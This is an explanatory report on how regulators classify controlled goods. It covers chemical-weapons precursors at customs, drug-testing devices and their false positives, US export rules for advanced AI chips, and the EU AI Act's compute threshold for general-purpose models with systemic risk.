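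Customs said it had no sign that anyone had used the isopropanol for sarin, and knew of no use outside the paint industry. But one member of parliament claimed that Belgium had rebuilt the Syrian government's stock. He pointed out that the shipments exceeded the amount destroyed under OPCW supervision, which Bellingcat puts at 133 tonnes. That comparison supports his claim only if the isopropanol sent to Lebanon also ended up in Syria, which nobody showed.

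When parliament debated the case in April 2018, the government announced no new controls. It said that customs was analysing what had happened and that ministers would wait for the court. The court later convicted the exporters, but a conviction alone could not correct a database or change which shipments customs selects for inspection.

### From the declaration to the laboratory

A controlled chemical can go through up to six checks as it leaves a country. The details vary by country, and most shipments go through only the first few checks.

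1. **Declaration.** The exporter or its agent states what the goods are, how much they weigh, where they are going and whether they need a licence.
2. **HS code.** The declaration includes a code from the Harmonized System (HS), the international system for classifying traded goods. Customs software uses it to find the duties and restrictions that may apply.
3. **Risk flag.** The software compares the code, the destination and the companies with risk profiles. If nothing matches, the shipment usually leaves without further checks.
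4. **Paper check.** An officer compares the declaration with the invoice, the safety data sheet and any licence. For isopropanol, the officer would look for the purity and the final buyer.
5. **Portable test.** An officer tests the contents with a handheld device, if one is available and it is safe to open or scan the container.
6. **Laboratory.** If doubt remains, customs holds the goods and sends a sample to a laboratory, which can confirm the chemical's identity and measure its purity.

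The later checks provide better evidence, but they happen only if an earlier one raises a suspicion. For the Belgian isopropanol, a paper check should have been enough if the documents named the chemical and its purity. If they did not, a portable test would have been more useful. But a device that can identify isopropanol may not be able to distinguish 94% purity from 96%, and only isopropanol at 96% needed a licence.

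### Why an HS code does not settle the matter

The Harmonized System was designed mainly for tariffs and trade statistics. Its codes have six digits, and countries can add more. Propanol and isopropanol share a code, although the Syrian sanctions entry covered only isopropanol. The code also doesn't indicate purity, so an exporter would declare controlled and uncontrolled grades of isopropanol under the same code.

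This limits what investigators can learn from trade statistics. Bellingcat reports that countries exported an estimated 1.28 million kilograms of the two alcohols to Syria from 2014 onwards, more than half of it from the United Arab Emirates and Lebanon. Investigators cannot tell from this figure how much was isopropanol, or how much of that was at least 95% pure.

A code for a single chemical is not enough to identify controlled shipments if control depends on the destination. In 2014 a Dutch minister told the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, that glycol, a coolant and raw material for plastics, needed a licence only if its end use was in Syria, partly because companies trade so much of it. The government used the eight-digit code 29053100 to list past glycol exports by country in an annex to the answers in Tweede Kamer (2014). But an officer could not tell from the code alone whether a drum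 needed a licence, because the same drum might be bound for a factory in Germany or one in Syria.

An officer can also look up the chemical's CAS number. The World Customs Organization (WCO), which manages the Harmonized System, publishes a guide to enforcing controls on strategic goods. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, the guide's annex lists more than 250 chemicals by CAS number but leaves out the chemical families in the Chemical Weapons Convention. An officer who relies on the annex can therefore miss a scheduled chemical that isn't listed individually. Structure-matching software is meant to catch such chemicals.

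### How countries settle disputes over codes

Two countries can give the same product different codes, for example when a chemical comes in a mixture. Under the Harmonized System Convention, they first try to settle the disagreement between themselves. If that fails, they take it to the WCO's Harmonized System Committee, which recommends a classification. If the Committee cannot settle it, the dispute goes to the WCO Council, the organisation's highest body. The recommendation binds the two countries only if they agreed in advance to accept it.

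The Committee also issues opinions on individual products, which customs services elsewhere can follow. The EU and each of its member countries are parties to the Convention, but together they have only one vote in the Committee. Representatives of the European Commission speak and vote for them, according to a Dutch government reply to the Tweede Kamer. A party that disagrees with a decision can enter a reservation and refer the matter to the Council. A Belgian official who disagreed with the classification of a chemical would therefore need support at EU level before the Union could raise the objection.

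The WCO creates new codes when it revises the system, usually about every five years. The current edition took effect in 2022, and the next is due in January 2028. Recent editions have given separate codes to some chemicals in the Schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which makes shipments of them easier to find. Giving every controlled chemical its own code would be impractical because the families in the Schedules are so large.

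In the meantime, a country can act alone by adding digits to the six-digit code, for example to separate isopropanol of at least 95% purity from less pure grades. An exporter would then have to state the purity range when choosing a code, and customs software could flag any shipment of the purer grade to Syria. This would help exporters who did not know the rule, though others could still deliberately choose the wrong code.

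Agreeing on a chemical's code does not settle whether a shipment needs a licence. Even if Belgium and Syria had agreed on the code for isopropanol, whether the sanctions applied would still have depended on its purity and destination.

### Warning the importing country

Governments control many ingredients of illegal drugs differently, by involving the importing country before the goods leave. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking lists these precursors in two tables, with stricter rules for Table I. Since 2006, the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), which monitors the UN drug treaties, has run an online system for pre-export notifications called PEN Online.

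The exporting country's authority enters the chemical, the quantity, the two companies and the expected date and place of arrival. The importing country's authority can then check whether the buyer exists and has a plausible use for that amount. It can object or ask for more time to investigate. The check adds evidence that an officer at the port of departure rarely has, because a false company or an implausibly large order is much easier to recognise in the buyer's own country.

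Notification works best when the importing authority answers quickly. If it does not reply by the deadline, the exporting country may let the goods leave without knowing whether someone checked the order or nobody read the message. Notification also does not help if the exporter declares the chemical as something else.

Asking the importing government to confirm the buyer would have been of limited use for the Belgian shipments, even though one of the chemicals, acetone, is in Table II because drug makers use it as a solvent. An importing government normally wants to stop chemicals from being diverted to make drugs, but the main fear with sarin was that the Syrian government itself would obtain the ingredients, so confirmation from its officials would have provided little reassurance.

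Acetone also shows how treaties can overlap without covering the same risk. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2018), it can be used to make nerve agents by less common routes. At the time, the Dutch authorities were conducting a separate criminal investigation into acetone supplied to Syria. An officer who checks acetone only against the drug tables would miss its possible use in nerve agents.

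### Controlling drug precursors in groups

Drug makers get around precursor controls much as they get around controls on the drugs themselves. When governments list a precursor, a supplier can offer a close relative that a laboratory can easily convert into it. These substitutes, which often have no other use, are called designer precursors. A notification system based on named chemicals does not cover a new one until governments add it to the tables.

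In March 2024 the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose member states decide what goes into the tables, began to control such chemicals in groups. It added 18 chemicals to Table I. Two are precursors of fentanyl, and the other 16 are precursors of amphetamine-type drugs such as MDMA and belong to two series of closely related chemicals. Governments had tended to add chemicals after traffickers began using them, but a series can include related chemicals that have not yet appeared on the market.

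These groups are much narrower than the American class of fentanyl-related substances or the large families in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Because they have a fixed number of members, an officer can look each one up by name, and exporting authorities can enter them in the notification system. But a supplier can still switch to a related chemical outside the 16. This is a reasonable compromise for border work, where officers need a list they can search, but governments will have to keep extending the list.

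### What portable devices can identify

A portable device helps most when the paperwork is missing or false. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officers use handheld infrared and Raman instruments to identify drugs, precursors and the fillers that dealers add. An infrared device measures which wavelengths of infrared light a sample absorbs. A Raman device shines a laser at the sample and measures how the light changes as it scatters. Both produce a pattern, or spectrum, which the software compares with a library of stored spectra.

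A Raman device can sometimes identify a substance through a sealed transparent container, which protects the officer. However, some samples glow under the laser, and the glow can mask the signal. According to GAO, both methods work best on fairly pure substances and have trouble with complex mixtures and small amounts. They are therefore better suited to testing a drum of solvent than a street powder with a trace of fentanyl.

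The Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security, CBP's parent department, examined this weakness in 2019 and found that the screening devices CBP used at ports of entry could not reliably identify fentanyl at a purity of 10% or less. Fentanyl smuggled over the land border is often that dilute, so the devices could miss the drug in shipments that officers there were likely to encounter. An officer who took the lack of a match as proof that a shipment contained no illegal drugs would let the fentanyl through.

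A new relative of fentanyl may also have no match in an outdated library, and nobody can add it until a laboratory has obtained a sample and recorded its spectrum.

Users also make mistakes. Laboratory scientists told GAO that untrained officers sometimes put too much of a sample into a portable mass spectrometer. This can slow the instrument down and contaminate the next tests, which may affect other people's cases. Officers without enough training may also not know when to distrust a result, especially for a new drug. These findings come from interviews and don't establish how often such mistakes happen.

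Paper test strips are cheaper and simpler, but they can react to the wrong chemical, and their quality can vary between batches. DEA officials told GAO that users can reduce errors by following the manufacturer's instructions and running controls, which are tests on samples known to contain the drug or known not to. If the strip gives the wrong result on either, the officer knows not to trust it. The federal measurement agency, NIST, has also paid for work on standards for the strips.

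### Wrong results and wrongful arrests

Measured error rates are easy to misread. In 2024, New York City's Department of Investigation reported on field tests of mail sent to people in the city's jails. It had items that tested positive for fentanyl retested, and about 85% of them contained no fentanyl. This figure is the share of positive results that were wrong, not the share of clean letters that the test wrongly flags.

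The rarity of the drug may explain much of the result, as with the parcels in the sorting centre. If one letter in 100 contained fentanyl, and the test caught 95% of those but also flagged 5.4% of the clean letters, 85% of the alarms would be false. The real proportion of letters with fentanyl is unknown, so no one can tell from the department's result alone how accurate the test is.

American police also use colour tests at the roadside, where a positive result can lead directly to an arrest. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center estimated in 2024 that police use such tests in about 773,000 drug arrests a year, and that about 30,000 of those arrests (roughly 4%) involve people who have no illegal drugs. No national authority counts these errors, so the 30,000 figure depends on the error rate the researchers assumed.

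A later laboratory test should correct the mistake, but it may come too late. The news organisation ProPublica found more than 200 people in Harris County, Texas, who had pleaded guilty to drug possession before a laboratory found no controlled drug in the evidence. A person in jail may accept a short sentence rather than wait weeks or months for the result. The screening test then decides the case, even if everyone involved knows it is legally preliminary.

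A false alarm about an industrial chemical usually does less harm to an individual, because customs can hold the container while a laboratory tests a sample. Holding many harmless shipments can still be costly, which pressures officers to raise fewer alarms.

### Devices that recognise a class

Manufacturers told GAO that they are developing interfaces and procedures that are easier for people without scientific training to use. These should reduce handling mistakes but will do little about dilute samples or missing spectra. A simpler display could also make a doubtful result look more certain than it is.

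Some newer devices depend less on the library. According to its manufacturer, one portable mass spectrometer already on sale can detect a relative of fentanyl in a sample even if its library has no spectrum of that drug. The company needed 18 months to develop the software. Researchers have also trained a machine-learning model to recognise new relatives of fentanyl from Raman spectra.

Such a device suits a class entry well, because an officer often needs to know only that a powder probably belongs to the class before seizing it. It cannot replace the laboratory, because a device that reports only "fentanyl analogue" would not distinguish carfentanil, which is in a different schedule, from the rest of the class. Software designed for relatives of fentanyl may also miss the nitazenes. Independent tests on new relatives and harmless powders would show how much of the manufacturers' claim is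 true at a border post.

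## Advanced chips and the exporter's own classification

A customs officer can test a drum of solvent with a handheld instrument, but cannot tell how fast a computer chip calculates by looking at or scanning it. Advanced chips are dual-use goods, meaning civilian goods that also have military uses. Governments leave the first decision about such goods to the exporter, which compares its product with the control list, decides whether an entry covers it, and applies for a licence if it needs one. Officials may never check that decision unless the exporter asks for help or comes under investigation.

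### Classifying a product under American rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, keeps the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code such as 3A090, in which 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment and components. An exporter compares the product's technical data with each paragraph of the entries that might fit. If none fits, the product is "EAR99", a residual class named after the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Most exports of EAR99 goods need no licence, but exports to some buyers and destinations do.

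An exporter who is unsure can ask for a classification ruling under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*. A request can cover up to six items, or more if the Bureau accepts that they are closely related. The exporter must supply brochures or technical specifications and either recommend a classification, with reasons, or explain which ambiguities prevented a recommendation. Because the Bureau starts from the exporter's own recommendation and documents, the process is well suited to resolving doubts about the wording of an entry but poorly suited to detecting false specifications.

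Part 748 sets no deadline for the ruling, though section 750.2 of the same regulations has long provided for an answer within 14 calendar days. It is hard to tell how many exporters request one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives figures for licence applications (about 30,500) and for enquiries by phone and email (35,516), but not for classification rulings.

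A ruling identifies the entry that covers the item, or classifies it as EAR99, but does not establish that the Commerce Department is the right authority. Weapons and much military equipment are on a separate State Department list, and an exporter cannot cite a Commerce ruling as proof that an item is not on it. The ruling also does not determine whether a particular sale needs a licence. The exporter can request an advisory opinion on that, but even an encouraging opinion does not oblige the Bureau to grant the licence later. Developers could also request rulings on AI models under a control on model weights, until the Bureau withdrew that control in November 2026.

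Many entries cover parts "specially designed" for a listed item. It is difficult to judge whether a part counts as specially designed when a manufacturer has slightly altered an ordinary one. The manufacturer can ask for confirmation that the change is insignificant, but the Commerce, State and Defense Departments must all agree. They consider, among other things, how much the part contributes to the listed item's performance. Careful engineers could disagree about that because no measurement settles it.

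Exporters in the European Union also classify their own goods, using the list annexed to the EU's dual-use regulation, and can ask their national licensing authority if they are unsure. All member countries share the list, but each handles its own licensing, so the German authority's answer does not formally bind the French one. Binding tariff information, the EU's ruling on a customs (HS) code, gives a trader more certainty about the code but does not settle whether the goods need an export licence. A ruling normally lasts three years, binds both the trader and customs throughout the Union, and appears in a public database where competitors can look up rulings on similar goods. The American Bureau does not routinely publish its classification rulings, so exporters learn little from one another's.

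### Measuring a chip against entry 3A090

Entry 3A090 covers the chips that train and run large AI models, and defines them by measurement. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Multiplying by it puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. For example, many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so their TPP is the same for both. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

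Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992, which is above the entry's main limit of 4,800. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion operations per second for data in which the chip can skip many zeros. Using that figure would double the TPP, but the entry's technical notes count only calculations without such skipping. The notes also use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so an exporter can usually calculate the TPP from a public data sheet.

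The first version of the entry, from October 2022, covered a chip only if it also had a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but had a slower connection, so it could sell the chip to China without a licence. A year later the Bureau closed that loophole with the rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), which replaced the old criteria with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b. Performance density took the place of connection speed, according to the law-firm note *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (Mondaq, 2023).

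Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's silicon made with advanced transistors. Without this measure, a manufacturer could divide a powerful chip into several small ones, each with a TPP below 4,800, and a buyer could connect them. Half an A100 would have a TPP of 2,496 but also half the area, so its density would still be about 6, high enough for the strictest paragraph.

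| TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 3A090.b |

If a chip fits both paragraphs, the stricter one, .a, applies. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them for data centres. Because of that exemption, classification again requires some judgment, and the seller controls how the chip is marketed.

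Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 change. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368. Its silicon measures about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9. Nvidia correctly classified it as outside paragraph .b, because both figures are just low enough. Its TPP is only 1.3% below 2,400, the level at which it would have needed a licence.

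An exporter still has to check that it is using the current text. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) corrected entry 3A090 less than a month after the Bureau revised it. The latest changes came in November 2026. A law firm's account of them in the National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), mentions no change to the limits in the table.

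### How the H20 came under control by letter

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, without changing entry 3A090. US export rules allow the Bureau to impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter. The letter to Nvidia, which the company disclosed to its investors, covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its connection bandwidth or a combination of the two. The annual report lists the restriction on the H20 "and equivalent chips" among the Bureau's achievements.

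The criteria include memory bandwidth, which TPP ignores. Memory bandwidth is the speed at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, and it often limits how fast a finished AI model can answer users. The H20 moves about 4,000 gigabytes per second, roughly twice as much as the larger-memory version of the A100, although it performs less than half as many calculations per second. A chip could therefore be well suited to running AI models and still fall outside the class.

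A letter takes effect quickly and can target one product, whereas rewriting the entry might catch chips that nobody is worried about. But only the recipient is sure to know about the letter. Another seller could read the control list carefully without learning that an equivalent chip needs a licence, and could hardly be blamed for shipping one. A letter also makes the entry's limits less reliable for a company planning its next chip, because a design within those limits today may need a licence by the time it goes on sale.

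The government soon became willing to license the H20. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal to secure licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

### Licences for the H200, and an independent test

The H200 is much faster, at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 15,824, more than three times the main limit, so its classification was never in doubt. The Bureau of Industry and Security used to presume it would refuse licences to send such chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, it considers applications for China and Macau case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per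 second.

The rule gives the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. At 1,307 trillion operations per second, the MI325X has a TPP of 20,912, which is 0.4% below the new limit. The Bureau seems to have set the limit to fit products it had already decided to consider. Because of the second limit, the seller now also has to report memory bandwidth, which the old calculation left out.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and exports may not delay American orders. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The H20 is far below both technical limits, but Nvidia made it for China, so it would probably fail the requirements based on American sales.

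One condition for classification is that, before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent American laboratory must confirm that the chips' TPP, memory and connection speeds are no higher than the seller stated. The laboratory may test a sample of each batch, but it chooses the sample itself. It must have no financial interest in the sale apart from its fee, and the Bureau can disqualify it at any time. The test is much stronger evidence than a brochure, but the exporter still chooses and presumably pays the laboratory, so a laboratory that often found problems might lose customers.

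According to US House of Representatives committee figures in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, the Bureau had approved 21 applications under this policy by 11 May 2026. They covered 879,868 H200 and MI325X chips, about a quarter of the number requested. But Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reported that same month that no H200 had yet arrived, partly because Beijing had discouraged buyers.

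Nvidia then sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H20 and the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them to China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

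Since 19 November 2026 the Bureau has also used TPP to measure whole data centres. A chip exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips, which agrees with the figure of 15,824 TPP per chip. The chip's classification has not changed, but the exporter now has to find out who will use it remotely.

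### When the maker must prove that a chip is outside the class

Self-classification works badly when the exporter does not know what it is making. A foundry manufactures chips that other companies design, and it may see only one piece of silicon from a larger product. If the designer lies about the product, the foundry can classify it wrongly in good faith.

Since 2025, the Bureau has therefore presumed that certain advanced logic chips exported by foundries and packaging companies belong to 3A090.a unless the exporter can show otherwise. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) describes three ways to do so, which depend on whether the Bureau has approved the designer or the packaging company, or whether the designer meets the criteria for being "authorized". Some of these rely on a trusted company's statement about the finished chip.

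The November 2026 rule narrowed them. When the designer or its parent company is based in China or one of many other listed countries, the foundry can generally overcome the presumption only if the designer itself is approved or authorized. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's account, points out that Israeli designers cannot qualify as authorized, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption. Some of their chips may be far below the limits in the entry. The presumption makes it harder for a dishonest designer to get a controlled chip made, but it also delays harmless chips.

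### Penalties for getting the class wrong

An exporter that misclassifies a product and ships it without the necessary licence has broken the law even if the mistake was honest. In 2021 the American company Keysight Technologies agreed to pay $6.6 million over exports of software that simulates radar and similar signals for testing military equipment. It had exported the software as a dual-use product to countries including China and Russia, but the State Department decided that it belonged on the munitions list. A Commerce ruling cannot exclude this kind of mistake, because it does not settle which department's list applies.

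In a second case from 2021, FLIR Systems, a maker of thermal cameras, paid $307,922 to settle allegations that it had given the government inaccurate or incomplete information while seeking EAR99 status for a new infrared sensor. The allegations concerned the request for a decision, not an export. The penalty was small for a large company, but the case shows the weakness of a procedure that depends on the applicant's own description of its product.

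Most cases do not involve wrong classification. The Bureau's annual report lists 11 settlements with exporters in fiscal 2025, excluding one under the separate rules on foreign boycotts. All 11 concerned the buyer, the destination or false statements, and in seven every item was EAR99. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, for example, paid $4.25 million for sending about 1,650 power controllers and related products to Huawei, a Chinese company on a list of restricted buyers. Classifying every part correctly would not have avoided the penalty.

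The largest penalties also concerned who the buyer was. Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay a $95 million civil penalty for supplying chip-design tools to a Chinese military university, and in February 2026 Applied Materials settled for $252 million over manufacturing equipment sent to a restricted company.

Exporters can also misread the rules about buyers. In November 2026 the Bureau stated that one of its existing controls on chips "for an entity" based in China had always applied when such a company bought the chips or was their main remote user, even if the chips went elsewhere. According to Holland & Knight, the Bureau advised companies that had broken the rule by reading it more narrowly to report themselves. A classification ruling would not have protected them, because nobody disputed what the chips were.

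### Whether sellers can be trusted to classify

The case for self-classification is mainly practical. The seller already has the design and the test results, which an official would have to request and learn to read. The Bureau took 62 days on average to process a licence application in 2025. If it also had to rule on every product, a distributor with 6,000 different parts would have to submit 1,000 requests of six items each, and most of the answers would probably be EAR99.

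The case against letting exporters classify their own products is that a controlled classification means delay and perhaps a lost sale, so a company has reason to stop looking once it finds an argument that its product is uncontrolled. FLIR's settlement fits this pattern. But enforcement cases cannot show how common the pattern is, because the government has no reason to penalise a cautious company that applies for licences it does not need. Mistakes in the seller's favour would dominate the record even if sellers wrongly treated products as controlled just as often.

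The lack of classification cases among the 2025 settlements is also weak evidence that sellers classify accurately. The Bureau made 1,840 end-use checks that year, nearly all after shipment, to see where goods had gone and who was using them. Such checks are good at finding false buyers but may never test whether the exporter chose the right entry. The Bureau could learn much more by reclassifying a random sample of products exporters had declared as EAR99 and publishing the error rate.

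Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to trust self-classification most where outsiders can repeat it. Anyone with Nvidia's data sheet can calculate the TPP of an A100, and a competitor would have good reason to expose a false figure. Outsiders cannot as easily check whether a part is "specially designed" or what a foundry's customer intends to build. A seller can also stay within the limits of entry 3A090 and still defeat its purpose. An independent laboratory would have confirmed that the H20 was below those limits, so the government would still have needed its letter to restrict the chip.

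## The European Union's class of AI models with systemic risk

The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law, puts extra duties on developers (which it calls "providers") of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Whether a model belongs to this class depends mainly on its training compute. The developer makes the first estimate of this figure, just as the seller makes the first calculation under American chip rules. Outsiders usually cannot tell from a finished model how much compute was used to train it.

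Providers of models in the class have to evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep them secure. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not apply to models in the class. Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce these duties, and it does so through its AI Office.

### How a model enters the class

A model first has to count as general-purpose, meaning that it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rough test, which a model passes if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech passes this test but isn't general-purpose, because it can perform only one task. The draft of April 2025 set this threshold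 at 10^22 FLOP, a figure that some commentaries still give.

Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

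The class is based on capability, so training compute is only evidence that a model belongs in it. This evidence can weaken over time, because the threshold is fixed at 10^25 FLOP while the most advanced models keep improving. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP several years after the Act will exceed the threshold but may be far less capable than the most advanced models of its time.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently takes a risk.

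### Notification and rebuttal

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will cross it. Providers normally know before they cross it, because they have to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance. The Commission therefore expects them to estimate the training compute before the run starts. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it.

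It can be hard to tell when a provider knows that its model will cross the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposed that providers notify when they commit resources to the training run. They also saw a need for clearer guidance on how certain a provider has to be.

A provider can argue in its notification that the model should, exceptionally, stay out of the class, but the provider carries the burden of proof. The European Commission wants benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's size, data and training techniques. It also considers how far the model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A model at 1.1 × 10^25 with mediocre results therefore has a much better chance than one at 10^26.

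A provider cannot get a powerful model out of the class by claiming that safeguards, such as filters, make it harmless. The Commission will treat the safeguards as a way of fulfilling the provider's duties. This seems right, since a provider could otherwise remove them once its model had left the class.

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. The duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or the Commission relied on wrong information, and the Commission can then reverse its decision.

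### Designating a model below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria: the number of parameters (weights), the quality or size of the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations, and the model's reach. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

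An ordinary model can therefore enter the class because many companies depend on it. In its FAQ, the European Commission gives reach, scalability and scaffolding (added tools and software) as reasons a model below the threshold may pose systemic risks.

Annex XIII does not explain how to weigh the criteria against each other. Two careful officials could disagree about the same model, much as chemists disagree over whether two drugs are "substantially similar". A designated provider does know when its duties begin, because they begin only when the Commission informs it. After six months it can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons, and it can ask again six months after each refusal.

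The Commission can also designate a model that crossed the threshold without the provider notifying it. The duties then apply from when the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify it.

### Estimating training compute

Providers may use any method that is accurate enough, and the guidelines describe two. The first starts from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved

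One of the Commission's examples is a language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Each chip can perform at most 989 trillion operations per second, and the Commission assumes that training achieved half that rate. The training compute is therefore about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, well below the threshold for systemic risk.

The second method starts from the model's architecture. For a standard language model,

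compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model processes. The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the limit.

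Comparing the results of the two methods can reveal errors. At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need about 84 days to perform 3.6 × 10^25 operations. If the provider's records showed only 40 days on those chips, one of its figures would be wrong.

The short formula works only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If the model with 400 billion parameters used only 40 billion for each token, its training would take about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. An outsider who knew only its total size would put it in the wrong class. *Training compute thresholds*, the study by Erben and colleagues, lists such complex architectures among the challenges of estimating compute.

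Unlike the American chip rules, the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its bit length. A provider therefore cannot reduce its total by training with less precise arithmetic, such as 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

### Which computing counts

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. It gives examples of what to include and what to leave out.

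| Activity | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| The main training run and later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data the provider discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the provider merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluations and safety testing | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
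| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

Synthetic data is text or other material that an AI model produces for training. The computation used to generate it counts even if the data is later discarded, and this can decide a model's status. Suppose a provider trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. It then uses the model to write 5 trillion more tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains on that. Generating the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and the extra training adds 0.6 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the threshold of 10^25. If the provider counted only the text it kept, the total would be 9.2 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

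The Commission reasons that the provider had to generate the bad samples to find the good ones, but probably only the provider knows how many it discarded.

When a provider updates its own model, the compute used for the update is added to the model's total. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that under the draft, a provider's changes to its own model could create a new model. The final version treats all the provider's later training as part of the original model's lifecycle, so a model can enter the class months after its release. A separate rule, based on one third of the original compute, applies when another company modifies the model.

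### Estimates close to the line

The European Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgement, it is accurate to within 30%. This margin does not affect the result for the model at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because even the lowest value in its range, about 2.5 × 10^25, is above the 10^25 threshold. But if the estimate is 8 × 10^24, the true value could be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25, so the provider cannot tell from the estimate whether the presumption applies. The same is true of any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25.

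In practice, whether a provider must notify the Commission depends on its central estimate of training compute. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations does not have to notify, though it should keep monitoring its compute use. One that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 must notify, even though the true value may be lower.

A provider near the 10^25 threshold can therefore choose assumptions that give the result it wants. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 22 days perform about 9.4 × 10^24 operations at 50% of their peak speed and 1.03 × 10^25 at 55%. Both assumptions are plausible. The provider has to document the one it used, so an official could question it later, but would struggle to prove bad faith over a difference of five percentage points.

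The margin of error matters most for companies just behind the leaders. The largest developers' models are probably far enough above the threshold that a 30% error would not change their classification.

### Whether compute still tracks capability

The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy but defends it as a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily, even before training, when there is no model to test. Benchmark results give more information about what a model can do, but they are available only later and depend on the quality of the testing.

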